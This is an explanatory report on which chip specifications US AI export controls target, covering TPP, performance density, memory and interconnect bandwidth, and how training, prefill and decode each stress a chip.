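# Which Chip Specifications Should AI Export Limits Target?

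## What an export threshold on AI chips is

An export threshold on AI chips is a numerical limit in a country's trade rules. If a chip's specifications reach the limit, a company needs government permission to ship it to certain countries or buyers. The United States introduced such limits in October 2022. They apply to AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors that do the large matrix multiplications AI models need. Examples include graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, has revised the limits several times since. Each major revision changed which specification they target: how fast the chip calculates, how fast it calculates for its size, how fast it reads its memory, or how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

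### Licences and control classes

BIS regulates the export of dual-use goods, which have both commercial and military applications. An export licence is a government document that authorises one specific transaction. About 95 percent of items exported from the United States do not need one, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*. BIS explains that whether an item needs a licence depends on its technical characteristics, destination, end use and end user. A chip threshold sets only the technical criteria.

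To apply a threshold, an exporter consults the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods. According to BIS's *Commerce Control List Classification*, exporters should read through an entry's subparagraphs and check whether their product meets the technical specifications there. AI chips fall under the entry numbered 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical products. A related entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit assemblies that contain such chips.

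A chip that reaches the threshold can still be exported if BIS grants a licence, which depends on the buyer and the destination. Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, worked out what the rules of October 2023 meant for the Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022 and the running example below. BIS would probably refuse a licence for H100s bound for China and would probably approve one for the Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French cloud company. It would judge a sale to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany case by case.

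### Why the rules list numbers and not products

The original 3A090 entry, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covers any integrated circuit that meets certain numerical thresholds, rather than listing forbidden products. A note gives GPUs, TPUs, neural processors, reprogrammable chips and custom-built chips as examples. The entry can therefore cover chips that nobody has designed yet, even from companies BIS has never heard of. It also covers a Chinese firm's own design when a foreign factory wants to manufacture it with American tools. A list of product names would cover none of these chips, and a seller could evade it by relabeling an old product.

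The drawback is that chip designers also know the limit and can design around it. After October 2022, Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes them as basically identical to the restricted A100 and H100, apart from slower links to other chips and, in the H800, slower high-precision arithmetic. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls by the think tank CSIS, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo responded that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around a "particular cut line" and it could still be used for AI, she would control it "the very next day".

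The government has sometimes restricted chips by name, in letters to a single company. In August 2022, according to an Nvidia securities filing, it told the company by letter that it needed a licence to export the A100 and H100 to China and Russia. In April 2025 it sent another letter requiring a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. Both letters also set performance limits, without which Nvidia could have sold the same hardware under another name. The first covered future Nvidia chips of roughly equivalent performance, and the second covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them.

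### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator has arithmetic units that calculate, memory that holds the data, and links that carry data to other chips. Each has specifications that a rule could limit.

The arithmetic units perform floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed in FLOP/s is the number of these it can do per second at its peak. This peak depends on the number format, which is how many bits store each number. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Fewer bits give less precision but more speed, and halving the bits usually doubles the speed, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. The H100 peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and about twice that in FP8. These theoretical peaks assume that all the units work at once, and real programs often run slower.

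The rules compare chips across number formats using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers. BIS's 2022 limit of 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion FP16 operations per second. The H100's TPP is more than three times that limit.

A large model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are stored in separate memory chips next to the processor because they don't fit on it. Memory capacity is how many bytes those chips can hold, and memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second can move between them and the processor's arithmetic units. The H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of capacity. A parameter in FP16 takes two bytes, so one H100 can hold at most 40 billion of them, with no room left for anything else. Its memory bandwidth is about 3,350 GB per second, so reading its whole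 memory once takes about 24 milliseconds.

The H100 reaches that rate because it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory layers placed beside the processor. Gaming cards mostly use GDDR, which is cheaper and slower.

A model runs on many chips at once if it is too large for one chip or would take too long to train on one. Interconnect bandwidth is how many bytes per second a chip can exchange with the others. Nvidia's NVLink connection gives the H100 an interconnect bandwidth of 900 GB per second, counting both directions, which is a little over a quarter of its memory bandwidth. The chip therefore gets data from a neighbouring chip much more slowly than from its own memory.

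### What AI models do with the chip

Language models read and write text as tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. During training, chips run huge amounts of data through the model and adjust its parameters a little after each batch. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning therefore includes a lot of ordinary text generation.

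Inference, which runs the trained model to produce output, has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole input at once. In decode, it generates the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. During both phases, the chip stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for the tokens it has already processed. This KV cache saves the chip from recomputing them, but the chip has to reread the cache for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and takes up memory that the parameters also need.

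### Which attribute each rule limited

The 2022 entry applied only to chips that exceeded both a TPP limit and an interconnect bandwidth limit of 600 GB per second. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect limit and introduced performance density (PD), which relates TPP to the area of the chip.

In December 2024 BIS began limiting exports of HBM stacks sold separately from processors. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that US controls on AI hardware had until then concentrated on processors. The limit is on a stack's bandwidth per square millimetre, and it does not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor.

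| Date | Instrument | Attribute limited |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First 3A090 entry | TPP together with interconnect bandwidth |
| October 2023 | Revised 3A090 entry | TPP and performance density, with lighter treatment for chips not meant for data centres |
| December 2024 | New paragraph 3A090.c | Bandwidth of separate HBM stacks, relative to their area |
| April 2025 | Licence letter to Nvidia | Memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination, at the level of the H20 |
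| January 2026 | Revised licence review policy | TPP and memory bandwidth, as ceilings for lenient review |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access | Total TPP that a data centre makes available to companies based in China and certain other countries |

The two rules from 2026 work differently from the others. The January rule, in the Federal Register (2026), did not change which chips are controlled. It lets BIS consider sales to China case by case, instead of presuming a refusal, for controlled chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB per second of memory bandwidth. The November rule covers the combined performance of many chips. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that an exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to such companies. About 760 H100s would reach that total.

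The table omits the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 because the rule mainly changed where the chip controls applied. It extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), but left the TPP and density limits unchanged. BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

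### Four tests of a good threshold attribute

The specification or combination of specifications that a limit targets should track usefulness for AI, be hard to design around, be verifiable from a data sheet, and exclude chips that do not matter. Past rules have had trouble with each of these criteria.

In 2023, BIS concluded that chips below its 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, so the limits had restricted some chips and allowed others that were about as useful. BIS's comparison was about training, and an attribute that ranks chips well for training may rank them badly for inference. Del Sozzo and colleagues similarly criticize the 3A090 thresholds for processors because they leave out memory size and bandwidth, which both matter a great deal for AI.

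A chip maker can easily design around a limit on an attribute that it can reduce cheaply while leaving the rest of the chip intact. Interconnect bandwidth was such an attribute in 2022, and Nvidia reduced it to make the A800 and H800. Buyers can also get around a threshold by ordering a larger number of weaker chips, which is why BIS added a performance density threshold.

How well the 2023 version worked is debatable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on governing AI through features of the chips themselves, concludes that it covered the relevant chips, because smuggling then replaced legal circumvention. The smuggling is good evidence that the threshold excluded chips that buyers badly wanted. But legal redesign continued. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits, and the government had to use the April 2025 letter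 to restrict it.

The 2022 rule relied on manufacturers' own figures, requiring exporters to use the highest value claimed in a manual or brochure. Commenters soon told BIS that the processing figure could be calculated in more than one way, and the agency rewrote the technical notes to make the criteria "clear, objective". CSIS considered interconnect speed harder to verify, because a maker could understate it or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change afterwards. Performance density cannot be calculated without the die area, which CSET's analysts could not find for some of the more than 100 chips they classified from public sources.

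A chip factory has even less information than an exporter, since it sees a customer's design files but has no technology for checking them against TPP or density limits. BIS therefore gave factories a cruder warning sign, which is a design that will have more than 50 billion transistors together with HBM. For sales under the January 2026 policy, BIS no longer relies on the data sheet alone. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from each shipment and confirm the specifications in the licence application.

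BIS also wants to avoid undue interference with commercial trade, and a limit that is too wide costs American firms sales without improving security. But harmless chips are difficult to exclude with numbers alone. CSET suggests that officials in 2023 probably wanted to lower the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600 to catch weaker data-centre chips that a buyer could use in bulk. The lower limit alone would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming cards. BIS used performance density to exclude the old chips, but for the gaming cards it had to ask instead whether the maker had designed or marketed the chip for data centres. A lawyer has to judge this from features such as the chip's connectors and from the maker's advertising. Some of the fastest gaming cards were still covered, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which passed the 4,800 mark. An exporter had to notify BIS at least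 25 days before sending one to China.

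## How training and inference use a chip differently

A chip finishes a task only as fast as its most heavily loaded part allows. If the arithmetic units sit idle because data arrives too slowly, faster units won't speed up the task, and a limit on arithmetic speed does little to restrict the buyer. Training and inference load the parts of a chip differently, so a threshold on one specification can slow one and barely affect the other.

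### The roofline model

Engineers often use the roofline model to work out which part of a chip limits a task. Williams, Waterman and Patterson introduced it for ordinary multicore processors in *Roofline* (2009). The model compares two times. The arithmetic takes at least the number of operations divided by the chip's peak FLOP/s, and moving the data takes at least the number of bytes divided by the memory bandwidth. A chip can usually calculate and read memory simultaneously, so the longer time limits the task's speed. Even if the chip did one after the other, the total would be at most twice the longer time, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online book by Google DeepMind researchers.

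Dividing a task's operations by the bytes it moves to and from memory gives its arithmetic intensity, in operations per byte. The chip has a matching ratio of its own, which is its peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a set of slides from a supercomputing course, uses the term "machine balance" for it. The H100's balance is 989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits any task with a lower intensity than that, and arithmetic speed limits any task with a higher one. As a formula:

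attainable FLOP/s = the lower of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

A task with an intensity of 10 runs on an H100 at no more than 33.5 trillion FLOP/s, about 3 percent of the chip's peak. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double the task's speed, while doubling the arithmetic speed would do nothing. The reverse is true for a task with an intensity of 1,000. On a graph of attainable speed against intensity, the limit rises and then levels off. Memory bandwidth sets the steepness of the slope, and TPP measures the height of the flat part.

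### Why batching matters

Language models do most of their arithmetic by multiplying data by large matrices of parameters, or weights. To process one token, the chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. An FP16 weight takes up two bytes, so the intensity is one operation per byte. An H100 would need 295 operations per byte to stay busy.

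Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, shows how large the mismatch between memory speed and arithmetic speed is. Its weights take up 16 GB in FP16, and an H100 needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read them from memory. The chip needs only about 0.016 milliseconds to do the 16 billion operations for one token, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

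The way out is to process several tokens together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every token in the batch, so a batch of *B* tokens gets 2*B* operations out of each weight. How To Scale Your Model derives the exact figure for an FP16 matrix with *D* inputs and *F* outputs. The chip does 2*BDF* operations and moves 2*BD* + 2*DF* + 2*BF* bytes, which gives an intensity of

*BDF* / (*BD* + *DF* + *BF*)

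This is roughly *B* when *B* is much smaller than *D* and *F*, which are in the thousands for large models. An H100 therefore needs a batch of about 300 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit, and Google's TPU v5e needs about 240. The tokens can come from one long text or many short ones.

Lower precision barely changes this figure if the chip also calculates in the lower precision. FP8 weights take half as many bytes as FP16 weights, but the chip does about twice as many operations per second, so the two effects roughly cancel.

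### Interconnect and capacity

The same method works for the links between chips. *How To Scale Your Model* considers a matrix split evenly across two chips. Each chip does half the multiplication and sends its partial results to the other, which comes to *D*/2 operations per byte sent, where *D* is the matrix's width. Batch size doesn't affect this ratio, because a larger batch increases the arithmetic and the data sent in the same proportion. An H100 can send 450 GB per second in each direction, so its links keep up with its arithmetic only if the matrix is at least about 4,400 numbers wide. *FengHuang* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research proposal for a new memory system, compares five language models with widths from 768 to 7,168, which fall on both sides of that threshold.

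The roofline model leaves out memory capacity. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, consider this a serious gap, because a chip running a language model can leave most of its arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth unused when its memory is full and it can't take on more work. They propose a second measure beside arithmetic intensity, the capacity footprint, which is the number of bytes of memory each request needs. A request needs room for its own KV cache and its share of the weights, and the share shrinks as more requests use the same copy.

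### Pre-training

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. For each batch, the chips compute the model's predictions, then work backwards to compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Developers can use very large batches because nobody is waiting for an answer. In an example from How To Scale Your Model, 128 GPUs process 512 texts of 4,096 tokens each. That is about 16,000 tokens per GPU, more than 50 times the number needed for an H100's arithmetic speed to become the limit.

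Arithmetic speed is usually what limits pre-training most, followed by the interconnect. After each batch, the chips have to gather the gradients and send out the updated weights, which is why Zhao and Liu expect the interconnect to matter more in training than in inference. Large models also have to be split across chips. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the largest language models grew 410-fold every two years between 2018 and 2022, while the memory of a single GPU only doubled every two years.

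Training also needs far more memory than the weights alone, because the chip has to keep intermediate results for the backward step. Gholami and colleagues divide a chip's memory by six to get a rough upper bound on the size of the model it can train alone. But developers can keep only some of the intermediate results and recalculate the rest, which can cut memory use by up to a factor of five while adding about 20 percent more arithmetic. A limit on memory capacity would therefore slow pre-training somewhat without stopping it.

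### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning alternates between inference, when the chips generate attempts, and training, when they update the parameters. Generation is mostly decode, where memory bandwidth is usually the limit. The update resembles pre-training. Because the attempts are already complete, the chip can process all their tokens together, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Which specification matters more therefore depends on how much time the chips spend on each phase.

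In reinforcement learning, whether generating text or updating the model takes longer depends on how much arithmetic each requires and how close to its peak speed the chip runs. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) estimate the arithmetic in training runs with a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. Generating a token takes about two. The update therefore needs about three times as much arithmetic as generating the same text, but a chip may do the update at a much higher fraction of its peak speed. If the update runs at 60 percent of the peak and generation at 20 percent, the two take equally long. If generation runs at only 5 percent, it takes four times as long as the update, or 80 percent of the total. Generation's share rises further when developers discard attempts before the update. This rough calculation leaves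 out prefill and the time that software takes to score the attempts.

Developers generating attempts during training have more freedom than a company serving the public, because no user is waiting. They can generate hundreds of attempts at once, up to the limit of the chip's memory, which makes better use of the arithmetic units. If some chips generate attempts and others update the model, the updating chips must also regularly send the new parameters to the others over the interconnect.

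### Prefill

Prefill processes the whole input at once, so all its tokens share one reading of the weights. With an input of 1,000 tokens, Llama 3 8B needs about 16 trillion operations, which take an H100 about 16 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, so arithmetic is the limit. The arithmetic in the attention step grows with the square of the input length, because the model compares each token with the earlier ones.

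Mixture-of-experts models weaken this pattern. Such a model has many groups of weights, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, has 256 experts in most of its layers and uses 8 of them for each token. On average, an input of 1,000 tokens gives each expert only about 31 tokens, about a tenth of what an H100 needs. Li and colleagues find that this kind of design has been making prefill more memory-bound. A company serving many users can counter this by processing several inputs together, so arithmetic speed still usually limits prefill.

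### Decode

Decode generates only one token per step for each user, so a chip serving a single user performs two operations for each weight it reads.

Gholami and colleagues compared two small models, BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once, and GPT-2, which writes one token after another. The two are nearly the same size and need about the same number of operations for a text of a given length, but GPT-2 took much longer on an Intel server processor because it had to read far more data from memory. The models are old and the processor was not an AI chip, but the cause applies to any hardware that stores model weights in separate memory.

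Operators batch users together to raise the intensity. With 100 users, the chip reads the weights once to produce 100 tokens, one for each user. Batching does not help with the KV cache, because each user has a separate one. The chip must read a user's cache to produce that user's token, so adding users adds bytes as fast as it adds operations. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that when each text in the batch has its own matrix, the intensity stays at about two operations per byte in 8-bit arithmetic, whatever the batch size. Patel and Singh conclude that memory bandwidth limits attention during decode regardless of batch size.

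The KV cache also decides how many users fit. According to Patel and Singh, Llama 3 8B needs about 0.54 GB of cache for a text of 4,096 tokens. An H100 with 80 GB of memory has 64 GB left after loading the weights, enough for 119 such users at most. The numbers below follow from the roofline model and assume that the chip reaches its full memory bandwidth:

| Users served together | Length of each text | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
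|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 tokens | 16.5 GB | about 200 | about 200 |
| 119 | 4,096 tokens | 80 GB | about 42 | about 5,000 |
| 3 | 128,000 tokens | 68 GB | about 50 | about 150 |

Batching 119 users raises total output 25-fold, but each user waits almost five times longer for a token. Even then, arithmetic takes only about 2 of the 24 milliseconds in each step. Memory fills up long before the batch is large enough for arithmetic to become the limit, so memory capacity and bandwidth together limit decode. With very long texts, only three users fit in memory, and total output falls by a factor of more than 30. A 24-millisecond step gives each user about 42 tokens per second, and Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives the same figure as the theoretical rate for an H100 that reads its whole memory for each token.

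Li and colleagues found that in Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the decode phase of inference needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as the prefill phase. The figure comes from an analysis of the model's workload, so it does not show how much slower decode would run on a particular chip. It also depends on input length, because prefill uses each weight for more operations when inputs are longer.

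In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) argue that memory and interconnect, rather than arithmetic, are the main limits on inference. Both work at Google, and Patterson co-invented the roofline model. They say that ordinary decode is short of memory bandwidth, and that mixture-of-experts models, long texts and reasoning models add a shortage of memory capacity. They list arithmetic as a main bottleneck only for diffusion models, which produce all their tokens at once and then refine them. They argue for new memory hardware and report no new measurements, but their conclusion agrees with the calculation above.

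Ma and Patterson are more concerned with the interconnect's latency, the delay before a message arrives, than with its bandwidth. A large model needs several chips to hold its weights, and those chips have to exchange short messages for each token. For a single user, one token's data in a model 7,168 numbers wide comes to about 14 kilobytes in FP16, which an H100's links can transmit in about 32 billionths of a second. The fixed delay of starting and routing the message can easily be longer. US limits on interconnect have targeted bandwidth, so a chip could stay under them and still have the short delays that help decode. Latency matters less as operators batch more users, because the messages grow.

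### Memory has fallen behind arithmetic

Chips have become less suited to decode over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted growth trends to 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Peak FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years, memory capacity every 3.29 years and memory bandwidth every 3.41 years. At those rates, peak FP16 speed grows about 130-fold in ten years, while memory bandwidth grows about 8-fold.

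The gap is narrower among the best chips of each year, whose FP16 speed doubled every 1.32 years while their bandwidth doubled every 2.68 years. The ratio of speed to bandwidth, which is the chip's balance in the roofline model, doubled about every 2.6 years. A batch large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy on one generation of chips would often be too small a few generations later.

These trends use peak specifications, and three one-off changes boosted them. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of the growth in FP16 speed to two of these changes, the hardware support for FP16 that Nvidia introduced in 2016 and the specialised matrix units that followed in 2017. The third was HBM, which in 2016 raised bandwidth to more than double the previous generation's best. Individual chips can also go against the trend. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory bandwidth,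 at 4,800 GB per second, so its balance is about 206 operations per byte, compared with 295 for the H100.

Other datasets also show arithmetic speed growing faster than bandwidth. Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 1.6 and interconnect bandwidth by 1.4. Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia GPUs increased 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth increased 17-fold. Their arithmetic figure is for 64-bit numbers, which AI models hardly use.

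Part of the reason is that memory stacks and links attach along the edge of a chip, and Li and colleagues note that quadrupling a chip's area only doubles its edge. On a bigger chip, a designer can therefore add arithmetic units in the middle more easily than memory around the outside.

### Where the simple picture fails

The roofline model gives an upper bound, and real chips can fall far below it. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) tested this for decode with a single user, which should be the clearest case of a task limited by memory bandwidth. Chen ran three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs, ranging from the L4, a small inference card with 300 GB per second of bandwidth, to the H100, with 3,350 GB per second. For each model and GPU, Chen compared the measured time per token with the time needed to read the weights and the KV cache at peak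 bandwidth.

With Qwen-2.5-7B and a text of 2,048 tokens, the L4 used 81 percent of its peak bandwidth and the H100 only 27 percent. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but produced tokens only a little over four times as fast, taking about 15 milliseconds per token compared with the L4's 64. Across the four chips, those with more bandwidth generally used a smaller fraction of it.

Chen suspected that the H100 was losing time between calculations. A GPU runs each step of decode as a few hundred small programs, and the computer's main processor launches them one by one. Launching them takes about as long on a fast GPU as on a slow one, so it takes up a larger share of the fast GPU's time. To test this, Chen used an Nvidia feature that records the whole sequence and replays it with a single launch. Chen decided in advance to reject the explanation if the H100 sped up by less than about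 15 percent or the L4 by more. The H100 ran 26 percent faster across ten separate sessions, and the L4 only 3 percent faster.

Launch overhead explains only part of the shortfall. Reading the data at peak bandwidth would take the H100 about 4.6 milliseconds per token. Replaying the sequence cut the actual time from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, less than a third of the way to that minimum, and Chen's experiments do not fully explain the remaining gap.

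The overhead also matters less when the chip has more to do in each step. When Chen served four users at once on the H100, replaying the sequence gained only 11 percent with short texts and under 4 percent with texts of 16,384 tokens. Commercial services usually batch many more users than that and run much larger models. Results for small models may not carry over to larger ones, since *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025), a study of large-batch inference, reports that the two reach different performance plateaus. Chen's result gives good reason to doubt that a chip with twice the memory bandwidth will answer a single user twice as fast. It is weaker evidence about a data centre serving thousands of users, where reading memory takes up more of each step.

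Training also falls short of a chip's peak arithmetic speed, though by less than inference does. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, an H100 usually achieves 80 to 85 percent of its peak.

### Which attribute usually binds

The table gives the usual case for a large language model on current data-centre chips. Batch size, text length and model design can change what limits a workload. The entries for reinforcement learning reflect its two phases.

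| Workload | Arithmetic speed | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity | Interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Usually binds, because each weight serves thousands of tokens | Seldom binds | Affects how many chips the model needs; extra arithmetic can partly replace it | Often the next limit, because chips exchange gradients and partial results |
| Reinforcement learning | Usually binds while the chips update the parameters | Usually binds while the chips generate attempts | Caps the number of attempts that a chip generates together | Matters during updates and when new parameters go to the generating chips |
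| Prefill | Usually binds, because the chip processes the whole input at once | Can bind for short inputs and mixture-of-experts models | Has to hold the weights and the new KV cache | Matters when the model is split across chips |
| Decode | Seldom binds | Usually binds, because each user gets one token per reading of the weights and KV cache | Caps the number of users that a chip serves together | Latency matters more than bandwidth when the model is split across chips and batches are small |

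## Total processing performance

Every version of the 3A090 entry has included a limit on total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed. This speed usually limits pre-training. Its usefulness to a buyer depends on the task and the number format, and the TPP formula uses whichever format gives the highest result.

### The legal definition

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full text of the entry, with this formula:

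TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate, or MAC, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. MacTOPS is how many trillions of MACs a chip can do per second at its theoretical peak. The formula multiplies by 2 because data sheets conventionally count one MAC as two operations. The speed on a data sheet is therefore usually 2 × MacTOPS, so an exporter only has to multiply it by the bit length.

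BIS rewrote the 2022 formula, which multiplied bit length by TOPS (trillions of operations per second), because the industry had no consistent definition of an operation. Counting a multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of two would have halved the result.

Many chips support several number formats, and the exporter has to use the one that gives the highest TPP. If the two numbers in a multiplication differ in bit length, the longer length counts, so multiplying a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input is treated as a 16-bit operation. The exporter must also use the chip's speed on dense matrices, which excludes any gain from sparsity. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since 2020 can run up to twice as fast, but only on models in which at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero.

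Exporters add up the TPP of all the processing units on a chip. According to CSET, they do the same for a circuit board, so a maker can't stay under the limit by mounting several weaker chips on one board. TPP can fall during manufacture, because makers often switch off part of a die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, when they test and package it. The full H100 die has 18,432 general-purpose cores, but the products Nvidia sells use at most 16,896 of them, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

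### What the formula gives for real chips

An H100 does 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. In FP16 the chip is half as fast, but each operation counts for twice as many bits, so the result is the same. The H200 has the same processor die, so its TPP is also 15,832.

The speeds below, in trillions of operations per second, come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, except for the RTX 4090's, which comes from Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*. The H20, H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 to its successor, Blackwell.

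| Chip | FP8 speed | TPP at FP8 | FP4 speed | TPP at FP4 | TPP under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | not supported | – | 2,368 |
| RTX 4090 | 660 | 5,280 | not supported | – | 5,280 |
| H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | not supported | – | 15,832 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 13,500 | 54,000 | 54,000 |

On the B200, FP4 is twice as fast as FP8, so both formats give the same TPP. On the B300, Nvidia made FP4 three times as fast as FP8, which raises the chip's TPP by 50% even though its FP8 speed is no higher than the B200's.

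Published figures for the B300 vary a little. Comparisons by Del Sozzo and colleagues imply a TPP of about 56,000. In Nvidia's GB300 systems, which link 72 Blackwell chips, each chip reaches 15,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, which gives a TPP of 60,000. The rule on sparsity also causes mistakes. Tom's Hardware wrongly assumed that the H100's FP16 speed of 989 trillion operations per second included sparsity, so it halved the speed and published a TPP of 7,912, half the correct figure.

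### The case for limiting TPP

Arithmetic speed usually limits pre-training, so a developer whose chips have half the TPP needs roughly twice as many chips or twice as much time. IFP treats operations per second as the most relevant measure for training. It estimates that Chinese labs could match a B300 cluster in FP8 training with an H200 cluster that costs about 50 percent more. When BIS revised the limits in 2023, it was also mainly concerned with the training of frontier models, the most capable of their time.

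Peak speed is hard to disguise because it depends on how many arithmetic units a chip has and how fast they run. A maker can lower it only by switching units off or slowing them down, which reduces the arithmetic the chip can do. The H20 uses the same die design as the H100, but Nvidia cut its TPP to about 15 percent of the H100's. Makers also want customers to know how fast their chips are, and exporters have to use the highest speed in any manual or brochure.

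A factory is easier to mislead because it has only a design file to go by. In 2025 BIS told factories to presume that any advanced processor they make for a customer is a controlled data-centre chip. A factory can overcome the presumption if a designer that BIS has approved or authorised vouches for the chip's TPP and performance density. For other designers, the test is transistor count instead of TPP, and the factory or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit for chips without HBM is higher, at 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

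TPP can be added up across chips. The export regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require licence applicants to sum the TPP of every chip in an order. A shipment of 1,000 H20s has a total TPP of about 2.4 million, the same as 150 H100s. Because TPP can be summed, BIS could also write its November 2026 limit on remote access as a total for a whole data centre. Memory bandwidth can be summed too, so this is a reason to prefer TPP to ratios like performance density, but not to a memory limit. The sum also measures only peak performance. IFP cites an Nvidia inference test in which the share of their arithmetic speed that H200s used fell by a factor of 3.5 when the cluster grew from 8 chips to 64 with poor links between them.

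Total processing performance (TPP) puts chips of every kind, from every vendor, on one scale. BIS (2026) gives the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X as examples of chips under its ceiling of 21,000 TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the same scale to measure the effects of policy changes. Nvidia's B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the fastest chip Nvidia could export under the 2025 rules. After the US government agreed to H200 exports in December 2025, the ratio between the B300 and the fastest exportable chip fell to 3.54.

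Weighting by bit length also corrects a common industry exaggeration. In 2024 Nvidia presented a 1,000-fold gain in AI speed over eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on its P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the P100 figure is for FP16 and the B200 figure is for FP4 with sparsity. In TPP, the P100 scores 304 and the B200 scores between 36,000 and 40,000, depending on the version, a gain of about 120- to 130-fold.

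### When four bits count as half of eight

The formula gives an FP4 operation half the weight of an FP8 operation. Whether that weight is accurate depends on what developers can do with FP4. A developer who can use only FP8 gets 2.3 times as many operations per second from a B300 as from an H200. If FP4 worked as well as FP8, the B300 would be 6.8 times as fast as the H200. The B300's TPP is 3.4 times the H200's, which overstates its advantage for developers limited to FP8 and would understate it if FP4 worked as well.

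IFP concludes that TPP can mislead when people compare chips from different generations, and reports separate estimates for FP8 and FP4. Without chip exports or smuggling, it expects the United States to gain 21 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it counts Blackwell chips at their FP8 speed, and 49 times as much at their FP4 speed. Its earlier estimate, which used TPP, was 31 times.

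The problem matters for a ceiling set close to current chips, but hardly for the 4,800 limit, which a B300 exceeds several times over in any format. Nvidia proposed selling China a Blackwell chip called the B30A, with roughly half the performance of a B300, and the Trump administration refused to allow it in 2025. Half of the B300's TPP is about 27,000 at FP4 and 18,000 at FP8. The B30A would therefore be over the 21,000 ceiling that BIS adopted in January 2026, but under it if BIS counted only FP8. Its 8-bit arithmetic would be only about 14 percent faster than that of the H200, which is under the ceiling.

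### How far FP4 training had spread by late 2026

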